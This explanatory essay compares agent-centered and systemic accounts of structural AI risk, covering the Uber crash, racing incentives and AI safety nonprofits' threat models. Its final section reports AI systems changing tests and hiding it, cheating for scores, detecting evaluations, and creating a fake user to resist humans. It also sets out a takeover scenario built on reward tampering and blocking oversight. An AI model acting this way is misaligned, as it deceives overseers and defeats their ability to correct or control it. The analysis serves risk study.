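# Agent-centered and systemic accounts of structural AI risk among safety nonprofits

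## What is the difference between blaming an AI agent and blaming the system around it?

Structural harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is lasting damage to how well an economy, a state or a culture serves people, whatever the cause. AI safety nonprofits disagree about what would cause it. An agent-centered account traces the harm to the goals or loyalties of particular AI systems, or of the people directing them. A systemic account traces it to incentives and institutions, so that replacing any one actor would leave the risk much the same. A group that blames the AI system will therefore fund different work from one that blames the race to deploy it.

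In an imagined country, the government has stopped answering to its citizens. Elections still take place, but votes and strikes no longer affect policy. AI systems do most of the work in the ministries, the tax office and the army.

An investigator with an agent-centered view would look for the AI systems or people responsible, in order to correct or remove them. The systems in the ministries may have learned goals that their developers never wanted and may now be steering policy toward those goals. That would be a failure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its operator or developer intends. Or the systems may be captured, meaning that they do exactly what their operators intend but serve a small group against everyone else.

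An investigator with a systemic view might find no culprit in the same country. Each ministry bought AI because it cost less than clerks, and firms did the same. Wages shrank, and the treasury came to depend on taxes from automated companies. The government no longer needs workers to pay taxes or soldiers to obey orders, so it has lost that reason to listen to them. This is institutional drift, in which an institution gradually moves away from the interests of the people it exists to serve. (When AI replaces people step by step and they lose influence along with their jobs, without any coordinated seizure of power, this is usually called gradual disempowerment.) Electing a new president or switching the tax office to another vendor's model would not change where the treasury gets its income.

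### Accident, misuse and structure

The vocabulary for this disagreement draws heavily on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's short essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* (February 2019). They observed that analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, for instance to make fake video for political disruption. Accidents cover systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders, although the causal chain is often much longer.

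The essay proposes adding a structural perspective, which looks at the environment and incentives under which people make choices. Its historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking train schedules forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, and on one prominent reading this helped start and widen a war that many states entered defensively. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. The essay concedes that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

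Influence runs in two directions, one of which is AI's effect on structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI lets a rival track missiles and submarines that used to be safe from detection, even a state with purely defensive aims has a reason to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. They saw the same kind of mechanism in markets, where AI could favor large firms by raising the returns to scale.

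Structure also affects AI, because existing institutions and pressures shape what people build and how they deploy it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, gives an example from medicine. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so a model that used spending as a proxy for medical need systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but missed it because the inequality was in the economy that produced their data.

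### The counterfactual test and the Uber crash

The perspectives differ on how much the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Someone worried about misuse expects a large reduction from stopping one malicious person, and someone worried about accidents expects one from a more careful engineer. People who take the structural perspective assume that in many situations changing one agent's behavior would barely affect the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

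*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, turned the test into a definition. Under its definition, a harm is structural if it arises from dynamics among several people, organizations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

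The main example in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay is a crash on March 18, 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel as a backup. Commentators first blamed brittle computer vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected her in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive brake would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars. The unit also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing it.

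That fitted the evidence at the time. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported a preliminary finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport crashes, that Uber had disabled an emergency braking system. Business Insider spoke with seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit, who alleged that its leaders were preoccupied with giving the chief executive a pleasant demonstration ride.

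The final investigation, in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), complicates the story. The car had two braking systems:

- **Volvo's factory system** switched off whenever Uber's software drove. Both companies gave technical reasons: the two sets of radar shared frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands.
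- **Uber's own software** held back hard braking for one second after it recognized an emergency, because Uber feared false alarms. If even the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert.

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, discarding her earlier positions each time. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about one second before impact.

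The claim that engineers turned off the brake to look good rests mainly on insiders' allegations, but it has some other support. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and ran Volvo's system alongside its own, which suggests that the technical obstacle had also been a matter of priorities.

By the strict definition of Shah and colleagues, the crash that killed Herzberg was not structural, because one change to one person or one machine would probably have saved her life. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its own braking system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

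The example still holds if the question is about risk over many trips. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. It had cut the crew of each car from two to one and rarely checked the footage from the cameras inside. The NTSB described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a machine that nearly always works become less attentive. Putting a different operator in the car would have made that night's trip safer, but it probably would not have reduced the risk much over the following year.

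The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It addressed one of its six recommendations to Uber and the other five to regulators or their association. It did not list competition between companies as a cause. The investigation therefore supports a systemic explanation at the level of the company and its regulators, but does not establish whether market pressure would have led another company to make the same choices.

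Only the operator was held criminally responsible. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and that the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain". The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The two conclusions are compatible because a court has to decide who is guilty, while the NTSB's own rules keep it from assigning fault.

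Recent work applies the same reasoning to the companies that build advanced AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes how choices that look reasonable to each department can combine into danger without a malicious person or a misaligned system. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) claims that a company can complete every safety process and still slide toward failure, because the slide happens through those same processes. This is drift in a narrower sense than the imagined government's. The argument also relies on an analogy with three earlier technological disasters, so it is more a reason to investigate AI companies than proof of what is happening inside them.

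### Why careful developers might race anyway

A systemic account of AI risk must explain why Uber's rivals would behave the same way, and the usual explanation comes from game theory. Suppose two developers each choose between working carefully and racing. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
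| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both were careful.

The result is a competitive equilibrium: no actor gains by changing course alone, even if all would prefer a different outcome. (Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, and this particular game a prisoner's dilemma. Economists use "competitive equilibrium" for something else, a market whose prices balance supply and demand.)

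If a developer who is careful on principle replaces B, A still races and now gets 4 points. Both developers would be careful if each valued the other's points as much as its own, but changing only one developer's values affects little except who loses. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make care the better choice for both, even if neither developer's values changed.

Real decision makers reason this way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the US to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed. Legislatures and courts can impose the penalty within a country. There is no authority above countries to do the same, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where rivals restrained themselves, at least for a while.

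The analysis depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. Suppose unsafe AI would hurt the developer who built it, so that racing alone yields only 2.5. Then each developer does best by being careful if the other is careful and by racing if the other races, and the problem becomes one of trust. Technical progress can also change the payoffs. If alignment took few resources and little time, a careful developer would give up little, and the temptation to race would shrink. Whether racing alone is really advantageous is an empirical question that can't be answered from the table.

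### Where the categories blur

Some of the people most worried about structural causes dislike the categories "accident" and "misuse". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wrote that most existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something as final) is structural, like climate change. He argued that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and many people will accept some risk to it for a large personal gain. The NTSB's vice chairman had also objected to "accident" in the Uber case, writing that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable.

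The replies to Krueger were mixed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents, and that newcomers need a way to distinguish an AI that kills against its makers' wishes from one that kills on their orders. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it sounds as if nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger called this a good point. Much of the disagreement was about connotations, as Byrnes suspected. But Byrnes also described a case that fits neither word, in which two countries are at war, each with AI that follows its generals' orders, and the human population dies in the crossfire.

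*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at risks rather than a category of risk. It therefore makes no sense, on this view, to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk. In a later comment, its author called even this vocabulary mostly an unnecessary abstraction, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and nobody can say where "mostly incentives" begins. Larger surveys also have trouble separating types of risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, but cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks in which many fit no single category.

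The distinction works better as a guide to where to intervene. Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the kind of remedy each needs, and acknowledged that the groups overlap. They set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply. But they noted that better alignment techniques would give regulators something concrete to demand.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, offers some support for both accounts. One model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can in principle reduce many harms at once. But the actors the experts held most responsible face competitive pressure against precaution, which is a reason to use regulation or liability. Similarly, in the imagined country, the interior ministry may run a captured AI system while the treasury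 no longer needs its workers. Both investigators would then be partly right, and they would disagree about which problem to work on first.

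## Where do the main safety nonprofits stand?

A nonprofit with a dozen staff can't work on everything, so its budget shows which of the two problems it puts first. The best evidence is its published threat model (its account of how AI would lead to catastrophe) and program (the work it pays people to do). In doubtful cases, the program should be the deciding evidence, because an organization can mention many dangers on its website while paying people to work on only one.

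Staff opinions are weaker evidence of a nonprofit's position than its spending, because a forum comment doesn't commit the employer's money and the people who comment may not be typical of their colleagues. Forethought, an Oxford research nonprofit that studies how society could get through a rapid transition to very capable AI, launched publicly in March 2025. In a discussion of the launch, one team member doubted that gradual disempowerment deserved much work but believed that two colleagues were quite worried about it, so the comment could be quoted to place Forethought in either the agent-centered or the systemic camp.

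### What four organizations publish

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds the plainest agent-centered account. It expects human extinction by default if companies build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment, and wants all AI development to stop until then. MIRI started in 2000 to speed up the development of such AI, but turned to alignment within about three years and focused mainly on it for most of the next two decades. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time. On its current *Research* page, MIRI describes alignment as "a fairly small part" of what it does and says that most of its effort goes into persuading policymakers to halt the development of ever more general AI.

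MIRI's older papers include technical alignment research, such as work on getting an AI to accept being shut down. MIRI still sees the problem as an AI with the wrong goals, but it now looks to governments for a solution rather than to technical work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give geopolitical instability and misuse as reasons for a halt, besides misalignment.

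The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees with much of MIRI's diagnosis but still pursues a technical solution. ARC expects today's machine learning methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. Its researchers look for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, and hope to use them to build AI systems that stay aligned. In the 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director described this work as a backup plan and guessed that existing alignment and control methods had a 20–30% chance of failing before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

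The director also thought it fairly likely that AI would take over because developers had badly applied methods that could work in principle. Developers would then be partly to blame, and a systemic thinker would ask what keeps them from doing better. ARC's program doesn't address that question, so ARC still belongs with the agent-centered organizations.

Forethought's best-known work is also agent-centered, but the agents are human. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from April 2025, is about small groups that could use AI to seize a state. The work planned in Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) includes research on detecting whether AI systems are secretly loyal to particular people or groups, and advice to AI companies on how their models should respond to people seeking power. The other topics range from deals with AI systems to space governance. Gradual disempowerment is not listed. Forethought's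 2026 budget without expansion is $4.1 million, enough for about 13 full-time staff.

ACS Research (the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group) is part of Charles University in Prague rather than an independent nonprofit, but it works closely with people in that field. It led the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, which gives an almost purely systemic account. The argument is much like the systemic reading of the imagined country whose treasury stopped needing workers. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours summarizes it in a profile also titled *Gradual disempowerment*.

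| Organization | Main cause named | Main remedy | Document relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Misaligned superintelligence | A halt until someone solves alignment | MIRI's "About" page and MIRI's research page |
| ARC | Misaligned AI systems | Alignment research on how neural networks work | ARC's home page and *Returning to ARC* |
| Forethought | People who seize power with captured AI systems, among several other problems | Safeguards at AI companies and in government, and more research | Forethought's coup report and Forethought's fundraising page |
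| ACS Research (university group) | Institutions that drift once they need people less | Monitoring and limiting AI's influence, and strengthening human control | Summary of Kulveit's paper by 80,000 Hours |

ARC's director was recruiting and Forethought was asking for money, so both had reason to stress in these documents what sets them apart. The ACS row has the weakest support of the four because it relies on another organization's summary of one paper written by several authors.

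### Organizations that are harder to place

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, is a mixed case. In May 2023 it released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify a cause, so people who fear misaligned AI and people who fear the race to build AI could both sign it, which may partly explain why so many did.

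The Center's other work puts more weight on competition. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which 80,000 Hours recommends as reading on gradual disempowerment. But the Center is also associated with a deterrence proposal in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to race ahead to superintelligence.

That combination makes some sense, because deterrence tries to create between countries the kind of penalty for racing that changed the outcome of the game with two developers. It treats rivalry as permanent and tries to make it less dangerous. An organization with the opposite diagnosis can therefore take an interest in the same policy. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, includes a world of mutual sabotage threats among its four scenarios, along with a global halt, a US national project and light regulation of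 private companies.

For four other nonprofits, a looser sketch has to do, based on the work that made their names and not on a current statement of their threat models:

- **The Future of Life Institute** is a campaigning organization. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A pause is compatible with either account, since it would delay a misaligned system and also suspend the race.
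- **The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)** studies how governments and companies could manage AI. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk, founded it. Its subject is institutions, but research on institutions can serve either account.
- **The Cooperative AI Foundation** funds research on how AI systems behave toward one another and toward people. It leans systemic, because two systems that each obey their owners can still end up in a conflict that neither owner wanted.
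- **The AI Objectives Institute** has built tools that help large groups of people deliberate. It also leans systemic, because it has treated markets and companies, as well as AI systems, as things that can pursue badly chosen goals.

The Future of Life Institute is also an example of how a list of publications can mislead. In December 2025 it released a podcast episode, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. The title is a systemic thesis, but an interviewer doesn't adopt every guest's view, and one episode is weak evidence of what the institute would fund.

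### Disagreement inside organizations

One Forethought team member doubted the value of work on gradual disempowerment for three reasons. They thought people would probably see the bad scenarios coming and stop them, especially with help from advanced AI. The more likely scenarios struck them as alien rather than clearly bad. And the outcomes that really would be bad seemed particularly hard to prevent.

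A critic replied that foresight wouldn't be enough, because these scenarios are social dilemmas, like the game with two developers. The critic also objected that "others will deal with it" is a bad reason to leave a problem alone. On the third point, the critic agreed that progress would be hard but considered the problem important enough to justify the effort.

The first point matters most for choosing between the two accounts. A warning is valuable if a particular AI system or person is the cause, because somebody can act on it. But if competition is the cause, a company that is alone in heeding the warning still loses customers to one that doesn't. So the team member's optimism depends on people being able to coordinate once they see the danger, and the team member gave no reason in the comment to expect that they could.

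The team member did see one practical consequence. The more someone believes in gradual disempowerment, the stronger the case for a single project, perhaps run by several countries, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Competing companies and countries would then have less reason to race. The team member was very unsure about this, and Forethought's other work gives good reason for doubt, since a single project would also be an obvious target for anyone planning a coup.

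People who agree that power concentration is the problem also disagree about its cause. 80,000 Hours published a profile of the problem, *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), in April 2025 and updated it that December. The profile describes three routes. A few people could seize institutions, some could become rich enough to bypass them, or most people could lose the ability to understand events and act together. The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about which route matters most.

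Her second route includes much of the systemic account, because a government that depends on revenue from AI companies could drift as the imagined government did, whether or not anyone planned it. The label "power concentration" therefore doesn't show which account a person holds.

Hadshar expanded on these differences in a forum post announcing the profile, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*. Some people fear a deliberate seizure of power, while others worry more about economic forces that favor a few people who never aimed at power. Within the first group, some mainly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state. Some see no meaningful difference between a takeover by humans and one by AI. She also observed that people often work on measures that would help against only one of these threats, and asked for more analysis of which threat matters most. She suggested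 that transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help against all of these threats.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problems

80,000 Hours, which tries to influence where people spend their careers, has ranked AI first since 2016, but for most of that time its profile of the problem was mainly about AI systems with goals at odds with human interests. In June 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list and explained the change in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Because so few people worked on power grabs, it thought the subject might need additional people even more than AI takeover did. It also allowed that the problem might turn out to be smaller on closer study, or add little once people had dealt with the other problems.

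Its career guide, which cites pages archived in January 2026, has three problems nearly tied at the top:

1. Loss of control of advanced AI
2. AI-enabled concentration of power
3. Engineered pandemics

80,000 Hours places gradual disempowerment in a separate group of emerging issues. It believes the right person could do even more good by pioneering one of these than by working on its top three. It also says there are no convincing proposals yet for preventing gradual disempowerment, and it labels its profile of the subject "exploratory".

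The top of 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* is thus agent-centered, or mostly so, and the systemic problem comes lower. The list ranks problems by scale, neglect and solvability, to find where one more person could help most, so its order doesn't show what 80,000 Hours thinks is most likely to go wrong. A likely and severe problem can rank low because nobody knows what to do about it.

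80,000 Hours ranks problems partly by tractability, which probably works against systemic ones. A small team can start an audit of a model for secret loyalties next month, but not a project to change where a treasury gets its income. Within her own topic, Hadshar similarly considers alignment audits and better information security at AI companies quite tractable, but thinks the replacement of workers and the widening gap in capabilities may be very hard to change. The ranking also counts neglectedness, which favors systemic problems because hardly anyone works on them. 80,000 Hours says its ordering is almost certainly wrong in some ways.

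### How many people work on each problem

According to the career guide, around 1,000 people do research on alignment and control. The figure comes from Stephen McAleese's September 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 nontechnical full-time AI safety researchers. The nontechnical group presumably includes people who study policy, so the number doing technical alignment research may be closer to 600.

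The estimate for power concentration is less well supported. In a profile last updated in December 2025, Hadshar gave her own impression that "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" were working on it, with even fewer full time. The career guide's figure is "tens of people", but its footnote cites a table of historical economic data, apparently by mistake, so the figure has no visible source.

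If "a few dozen" means about 40, alignment and control have roughly 25 times as many people, but the gap depends heavily on who is counted. Hadshar leaves out the many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society who work on concentrated power in general, because AI isn't their focus. An economist who studies monopolies or a lawyer who defends the independence of courts may be doing useful work on the problem without appearing in any estimate. People may also be doing uncounted work on gradual disempowerment, for which 80,000 Hours gives no headcount.

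80,000 Hours gives a much larger total of under 10,000 people worldwide working to reduce the risks from AI. It doesn't explain how it got that number or what the people outside the narrower counts do. These estimates are too rough to show how many more people are needed to work on power concentration, though they can support the claim that few do so now.

### What the funders think

80,000 Hours discloses in its profile of gradual disempowerment that its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In the same profile, 80,000 Hours suggests Coefficient Giving and Forethought as places to research the subject.

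The three organizations have several other ties:

- 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving and Forethought among the groups whose research and advice inform its ranking.
- Forethought's *Donate* page tells potential donors that its research shaped that ranking.
- Hadshar, who wrote the profile of power concentration for 80,000 Hours, is a researcher at Forethought, and her biography, Forethought's *Rose Hadshar*, mentions earlier contract work for Open Philanthropy.
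- Coefficient Giving has evaluated Forethought and recommends it to other donors, as does Longview, which advises philanthropists. Forethought reported both endorsements when it asked for another $3.9 million.

All three treat power concentration as urgent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated the question separately. None of this shows that a funder bought a place on the list, since the influence could just as well have run from Forethought's research to the funder.

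Coefficient Giving's endorsement of Forethought is a position of the organization, but how it ranks the risks against each other is less clear. A staff member, replying to Hadshar's post, rated power concentration as at least as great a risk as AI takeover and questioned whether the safety community had been right to focus on misalignment. The commenter hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027, and expected the first 50 or so to find the work difficult. This is one person's opinion, but the commenter also invited people with plans in the area to apply to the team at Coefficient Giving for money to change careers.

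## How could misaligned or captured AI agents cause harm across a whole society?

An agent-centered account has to explain how a fault in particular AI systems, or the ambition of a few people, could harm a whole country. One possibility is an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody chose for them and seize decisive power against human wishes. The other is a coup by a small group that has captured AI systems and so no longer needs anyone else's cooperation.

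### How training could produce aims nobody chose

The takeover argument starts with the way developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line. To make a modern AI system, a developer gives it tasks, scores its attempts and automatically adjusts the numbers inside it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Nobody writes down the aims that result. (An "aim" here is an outcome that a system's behavior steers toward in many different situations, whether or not the system is conscious.)

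In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview transcript in the magazine Persuasion, MIRI president Nate Soares told Yascha Mounk that developers grow AI systems, and that people should think of them as closer to a strange alien organism than to a traditional computer program. His example was an AI that was supposed to solve a programming problem but instead changed the tests that checked the solution. Some users reported that when they complained, it admitted the mistake, then changed the tests again and hid the change. Soares concluded that the AI in some sense knew what its users wanted and did something else. A few user reports can't establish how common this is, but they do suggest that an AI can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

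Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gave a longer version in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto on November 9–11. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training reinforces the answers people rate highly. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but spoke only for himself. According to the summary published with the lectures, current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Developers can penalize the cheating they catch, but some models then learn to cheat more cleverly. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compared this to a student who gets hold of the test answers and earns an excellent grade without learning anything.

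*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an AI can acquire the wrong aim, misspecification and misgeneralization. Suppose a tax office trains an AI to settle disputes. If the office scores the AI by how many cases it closes, the AI may learn to wear taxpayers down until they give up. This is misspecification, because the office rewarded the wrong thing. If the score does measure fairness, but every fair settlement in training also pleased the supervisor, the AI may learn to please supervisors instead. This is misgeneralization, and the office can't detect it from the training cases, because both aims lead to the same behavior there.

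A central question is how far good behavior carries over to new situations. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model of this. A principal, such as an AI developer, can train an agent in only some situations. The agent does as it was trained in those situations and follows its own preferences in all others. Its preferences differ from the principal's by some bias, which training can also shift. The agent adopts the new bias that minimizes a weighted average of its loss under its old preferences and its loss under its new ones.

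If the principal knows which biases are possible, and full alignment is one of the possibilities, it helps for the agent to have more flexible preferences. The best training then overcorrects, prescribing more than the principal wants in the trained situations to bring the agent's behavior in other situations closer to what the principal wants. But if any pattern of bias is possible, this carryover has no value, and flexible preferences can even do harm. The model doesn't establish which case describes real AI systems. Soares and Christiano are in effect betting that developers know too little about the possible biases to rely on the favorable case.

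### How those aims could lead to a takeover

An AI that pursues high scores could become dangerous without being hostile to anyone. If the task is hard enough, the surest way to a high score is to control the grading. People would object if they noticed, so the AI would also do better by keeping them from noticing or intervening. Michael Cohen (2026) states more generally in *The loss of control of AI* that an agent trained to maximize long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward, if it can do so confidently, and that this requires blocking human control. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite Cohen's earlier formal work for the claim that tampering with the reward while protecting oneself is the optimal strategy wherever it is feasible. Many other goals would create similar incentives, because money, computers and freedom from being shut down help with nearly everything.

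The condition "if it can do so confidently" matters because an AI that would probably be caught gets a better score by behaving well. A weak system with dangerous aims could therefore have the same clean record as a weak system with good aims, and the difference would appear only once the dangerous system became strong enough to win.

Developers may supply much of that strength themselves. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which gives AI systems access to the code and computers that produce their successors. In his second lecture, Christiano said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster, as reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The systems could also gain human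 help by finding allies or playing rival groups against each other. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) summarized his scenario as a snowball in which AI gains control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits people until humans have lost all control.

Christiano treats the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as an early, small failure of the same kind. He worries about a similar failure in the systems of 2028.

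He gave several reasons why people might fail to stop it:

- AI systems can recognize a test and adjust their behavior to what they believe the evaluator wants, so good results don't settle how they will behave in use.
- AI development may soon be so hard to follow that people need AI to check other AI, as Christiano predicted in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment*. The checkers could have the same faults as the systems they check.
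- During a shutdown, AI systems could spread confusion about who was to blame. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quoted him as saying that a person on the street might not know whether AI, the government or the technology companies had caused the problem.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who introduced the lectures, compared humans supervising smarter machines to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano described a UK government evaluation in which a Claude agent met human resistance and created a fake user to argue its side.

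Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems make the decisions people make today, and that anyone trying to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterward. Even if they didn't, people would have lost the ability to decide their own future. The economy, the state and the culture would all be damaged at once, so a fault that began in a few AI systems would have become structural harm.

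### What Christiano's probability means

Christiano said he had no quantitative model behind his estimates and no set of similar past events to calculate them from. He said any number would express someone's subjective opinion. The estimates also rest on different assumptions. The September figures below come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which took them from Gizmodo. The one-year estimates from November come from a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

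| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year, 15% within three | None reported | Infobae |
| November 9 | "High risk" of AI takeover within three years | Everything considered | Christiano |
| November 9 | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Christiano |
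| November 9 | "Exceptionally high" | Governments respond in realistic ways | Christiano |
| November 16 | More like 10% than 1% within one year | Everything considered | Patel |
| November 16 | Significantly more than 10% within one year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Patel |

Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumes that the world develops AI as fast as it possibly can. He doesn't expect that to happen, so he hopes the real probability is much lower. El Diario de Sonora left out the condition and reported the coin flip as his estimate for the coming years. Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, but that is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not of whether it would take over.

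His one-year estimate may have changed less since September than the wording suggests, because 4% isn't far from a fair reading of "more like 10% than 1%". But he said recent events had changed his mind about speed. He argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating from one half to about two thirds. He called the data behind this low-confidence. Some of it is also not public. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks examining data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but couldn't publish the results.

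As director of ARC, an alignment nonprofit, Christiano has an interest in people taking the problem seriously. But he hasn't oversold his own solution, putting ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

### Can developers fix the failures as they appear?

The takeover argument depends most heavily on the premise that an irreversible failure will occur before developers learn how to prevent it. If every failure stays small enough to study and repair, an AI that cheats is a faulty product like many others.

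Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, thinks developers will keep up with alignment problems as they arise. In the passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why airplanes crash. They discover metal fatigue, require inspections, and move on to the next problem. They also test and monitor planes to find problems before a crash. Decker expects the same methods to work on AI, and he thinks research on future systems' problems is mostly pointless until those systems exist.

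Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied with a story in which Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons enslave him and beat him for mistakes and escape attempts. He learns to avoid both. The demons, who number only about ten thousand, then decide to make about ten million copies of him and his friends and give them superhuman strength. Alexander asks Decker whether such training would work on him.

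The story shows a weakness in the comparison with airplanes. A cracked engine part doesn't behave better when an inspector looks at it, but a very capable AI might. People can also learn from a plane crash because the rest of the aviation system survives it, and they may not get that chance after such an AI fails. But Alexander's captive wanted freedom before the demons began training him, while an AI may have no aims except those that training produces. Alexander's reply therefore works only if training leaves the AI with dangerous aims, which is part of what Decker disputes.

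A system with bad aims might stop well short of a takeover. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, mostly agrees with Christiano but lists several milder outcomes. The AI might get its high score and have no use for more control, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time. thezvi suspects that many people doubt the escalation step in particular. These possibilities make any one incident less likely to escalate, but they don't remove the danger if developers keep training more capable systems and a single irreversible failure would be enough.

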